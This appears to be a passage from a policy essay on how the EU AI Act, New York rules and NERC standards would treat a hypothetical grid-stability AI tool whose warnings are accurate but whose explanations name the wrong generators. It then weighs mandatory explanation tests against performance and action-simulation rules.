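Suppose a European utility buys a tool in 2028 that warns when the grid is close to instability. The warnings are accurate, and each one names the generator that supposedly contributed most. Engineers find the names plausible, but the model's warnings depend on the loading of a distant line. Lowering the named generator's output barely changes the risk.

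The supplier first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. If the tool's documents describe it as supporting decisions on grid stability, it matches the Commission's high-risk example. If they describe it as one precaution among several, it looks more like the example the Commission excludes, and the high-risk duties may never apply.

Even if the tool is high-risk, the accuracy requirement will not expose the fault, because the warnings are accurate. The supplier can also describe the explanation feature in the instructions without checking it. Article 14 gives the supplier a good reason to test whether the named generator affects the model's output, but does not expressly require it. No outside body has to inspect the tool before it goes on sale, because Article 43 lets suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance.

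The utility has duties too. Article 26, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires it to take suitable measures to use the tool properly. If an engineer simulates the change the explanation suggests, the results will show that the grid is still close to its limit. If the utility then has reason to think the tool endangers safety, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the tool. But the Act does not specifically require the simulation, which is ordinary engineering practice.

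The simulation also cannot show whether the explanation was wrong about the model or the model was wrong about the grid. To find out, the supplier would have to change the value for the generator's output that is fed into the model and see whether the predicted risk changed.

If nobody runs a simulation, the fault may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights obligations; or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss would not qualify, and a two-hour blackout that harmed nobody might not either.

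In New York, the utility would have to list the tool in its inventory, but the listing would not reveal the fault. The half-hourly assessment under NERC's standard might show that the grid was still at risk. If it did, the operator would have to address that risk, but nobody would be required to correct the tool's explanation.

### Testing explanations or regulating performance

A mandatory test could catch this fault before the tool was sold. The supplier would take 200 states that the tool had flagged, change the named generator's output in each, recalculate the flows and record how much the predicted risk changed. It would then do the same with randomly chosen generators. If changing the named generators' output affected the risk no more than changing that of the random ones, the explanation would be useless for deciding how to act.

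The supplier should run this test because it has the model, while a utility may not have the right to send the model so many queries. Suppliers have little commercial reason to volunteer, since a tool with plausible explanations can sell as well as one with faithful explanations. They will already have to declare their tools' accuracy under Article 13, so declaring a test result for explanations would be a small addition.

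The main difficulty is choosing a test to write into law, because explanations that would mislead an operator can score well on both deletion tests and trust scores. Suppliers would tune their products to whatever measure the law named. Some might avoid the test by removing explanations, since Article 13 seems to allow their removal. Operators would be better off without the unfaithful explanations but would also lose some good ones.

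Regulators could instead limit missed warnings and false alarms, and require every utility to be able to operate without the AI. These rules don't depend on unsettled research about explanations, and they protect against failures that no explanation would reveal. But they wouldn't expose the fault in the stability tool, because its warnings are accurate and its performance would never fall below the threshold that triggers operation without the AI.

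A rule about actions would work better. If operators had to simulate any switching or change in generation that an AI system prompted, they would find that lowering the named generator's output did not help. This rule is the sensible place to start because grid operators already run many of these simulations and it does not require agreement on how to measure faithfulness.

It would not help a water-plant crew that needs to know which sensor to inspect, or an analyst deciding whether to close an intrusion alert. For the tools they use, a testing requirement looks worth the cost, provided the law specifies the claim to be tested and leaves the method open. A supplier who says that its alarm identifies the faulty component should have to publish how often it does so on known faults. This would measure whether the explanation is right about the plant, which is what the crew needs to know, but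 not whether it is faithful to the model. The water-plant results suggest that the figure can be low, and a buyer would want to see it before signing a contract.
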